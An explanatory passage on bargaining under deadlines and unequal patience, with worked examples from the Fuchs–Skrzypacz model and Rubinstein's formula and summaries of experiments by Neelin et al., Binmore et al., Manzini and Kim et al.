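A shorter deadline can cause more negotiations to fail even when people bargain in much the same way. Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019), in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, gave pairs different amounts of time to divide a sum of money. Each person had a reference payoff from an earlier, larger budget, and the two reference payoffs added up to more than the money now available. First proposals, concessions and agreed terms were very similar across time limits. With less time, however, more pairs failed to agree and fewer settled on an equal split. Failures increased more when the first proposals were further apart.

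Last-moment deals made up a larger share of agreements under time pressure, but not of all negotiations. For example, suppose 90 of 100 pairs agree when they have plenty of time, 27 of them at the last moment. With less time, 75 agree, 27 of them at the last moment. The share of last-moment deals rises from 30% to 36% of agreements but remains 27% of all negotiations. Studying only completed deals can therefore exaggerate the deadline effect.

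### Inferring a hidden deadline from a late agreement

Agreements come late even when the deadline is known, so a late agreement alone does not show that anyone was hiding a deadline. In 2013, William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz showed that a known deadline and a private valuation can produce late agreements. In their model, a seller can't commit to future prices. As the time between offers shrinks, some buyers trade gradually before the deadline and many trade exactly when it arrives.

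A two-round game shows why. The seller has no costs and names a price in each round. The buyer values the good at between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and only the buyer knows this value. Both parties have a discount factor of 0.9.

1. If buyers with valuations up to k are left in the last round, the seller asks for k/2, and half of them accept.
2. A buyer with a valuation of exactly k must be indifferent between paying now and waiting for the lower price. The opening price must therefore be 0.55k.
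3. The seller's average revenue is highest when k is $84.60. It opens at $46.50 and lowers the price to $42.30 in the last round.

About 15% of buyers accept the opening price, 42% buy in the last round and 42% never buy. The seller would like to promise not to lower its price, but it has no reason to keep that promise once the buyers with the highest valuations have bought.

More frequent offers let the seller lower its price in smaller steps. In the limit, the same example gives these results:

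| Value of a payoff remaining at the deadline | Trade before the deadline | Trade at the deadline | No trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 7% | 7% |

With little discounting, nearly all trade happens at the deadline, because buyers lose almost nothing by waiting for a better price. Fuchs and Skrzypacz also find that when missing the deadline has worse consequences, more trade happens and a larger share of it comes at the last moment.

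Agreement may also come late because of obstinate types, or because bargainers wait to make the last offer, as in Gneezy and colleagues' game. Wittbrodt adds forgetfulness, which may be realistic for organisations, such as a prosecutor's office where different attorneys handle successive stages of a plea bargain.

The terms of late agreements and the rate of failure provide more evidence about the cause of delay than the timing does. In the waiting equilibrium, one side gets everything and the talks never fail. In Fuchs and Skrzypacz's model, the price falls gradually and some talks fail even though both sides would have gained from a deal. If the final offer is a surprise ultimatum, the party that makes it should do unusually well. These differences can be hard to detect because people's concern for fairness moves the terms towards an even split whatever the cause of the delay. A more reliable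 test would be to record each side's deadline before the talks and check whether agreements come at the earlier deadline.

### Unequal discount factors

Experiments often imitate discounting by shrinking the pie after each refusal. In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining* (Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel, 1986), the first player consistently offered the other an amount equal to the whole second-round pie. This is the equilibrium offer only when the game has two rounds. With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, the responder should get half the pie in a two-round game but a quarter in a three-round game. Offering half in both games suggests that the players looked only one round ahead.

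In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* (2007), Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson gave players unequal discount factors. The results supported Rubinstein's prediction in some conditions but not in others, and learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. A model of short-sighted learning predicted fairly well whether an opening proposal would be above or below the final agreement in the previous game.

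In a simple version of such a model, each player expects a refusal to lead to the last agreed division one round later. Suppose party 1's discount factor is 0.9, party 2's is 0.5, and the last agreement was an even split:

1. If party 1 opens, it expects party 2 to value a refusal at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It therefore asks for 0.75.
2. If party 2 opens the next game, it expects party 1 to value a refusal at 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. It offers that amount and keeps 0.325.
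3. If they continue to take turns opening and accept each other's offers, party 1's share approaches 0.909 when it opens and 0.818 when party 2 does.

These are the shares that Rubinstein's formula gives. Players can therefore reach the equilibrium without solving the game, but only if they accept the unequal offers along the way. To explain how far the real proposals moved, Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson had to assume that players also tend to refuse inequitable offers.

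In these experiments, players received their money at the end of the session, however many offers they had refused. *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) reports that only one earlier bargaining experiment, Manzini (2001), made players wait longer for their money if they disagreed. Manzini first measured each player's discount factor and then told the proposers their opponents' factors. An immediate agreement paid out the next day and a second-round agreement a month later.

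In a two-round game, the share offered should equal the opponent's discount factor, but the offers were almost unrelated to the discount factors the proposers had learned. Manzini concluded that bargaining distracts people from thinking about time.

Kim and colleagues made the difference in patience more visible. They had 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, bargain in pairs over $50. After each refusal, the game had a 25% chance of ending. Otherwise, it continued immediately, but the refusal delayed one player's eventual payment by a week and the other's by a month. Both players knew this. Each student played ten games and was paid for one.

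About half of the opening proposals were equal splits, and nearly three quarters of first offers led to immediate agreement. The weekly players still had an advantage over the monthly ones, worth on average less than 3.5% of the money, or $1.75.

That difference is small, but the theory may not predict a much larger one. Suppose people discount money by 1% per week. Allowing for the chance that the game ends, the discount factors per round are 0.743 for a weekly player and 0.720 for a monthly one. According to Rubinstein's formula, a weekly player making the first offer should ask for 60.1% of the money and a monthly player for 55.4%, a difference of only 4.7% of the money. The large number of equal splits is stronger evidence against the formula, because both types should ask for more than half.

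Two further treatments tested whether a single discount factor can describe people's impatience. In one, Kim and colleagues postponed all payments by an extra week, so even an immediate agreement paid nothing that day. The weekly players' advantage was no longer significant. In the other, each refusal delayed both players' payments by a week, but only one player's payments were postponed by the extra week at the start. With a constant discount factor, the extra week would make no difference, because it would reduce all of that player's payoffs by the same proportion. Yet the players with the extra week did better. Their opponents had to give up money that day to hold out, while they themselves were choosing between two later dates. This fits present bias and suggests that people expect it in others and take advantage of it.

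Heggedal and McKay (2024) paired weekly and monthly players with a known deadline of two or three rounds instead of random termination. Kim and colleagues report that the findings on patience were the same.

Kim and colleagues also measured some subjects' own time preferences, which had almost no statistically significant relationship with how those subjects bargained. Patience seems to matter mainly when the other side can see it, which may be why the payment schedules affected bargaining and the subjects' private preferences did not. Manzini's proposers also had information about their opponents' patience, but a measured discount factor is harder to use than a rule that one player waits a week and the other a month.

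No experiment described here tests Rubinstein's cut-off for an unknown discount factor. Kim and colleagues told both players the payment schedules and chose the 25% risk of termination partly because it creates large expected losses from screening and signalling. The theorem requires that the weak type, here the monthly player, want to pass for the strong one. With a discount of 1% per week, this condition would fail under the 25% risk but hold without it. Without the risk, a weekly player who did not know the opponent's schedule should make a screening offer if they thought the chance of a monthly opponent was above about 40%, and a pooling offer otherwise.
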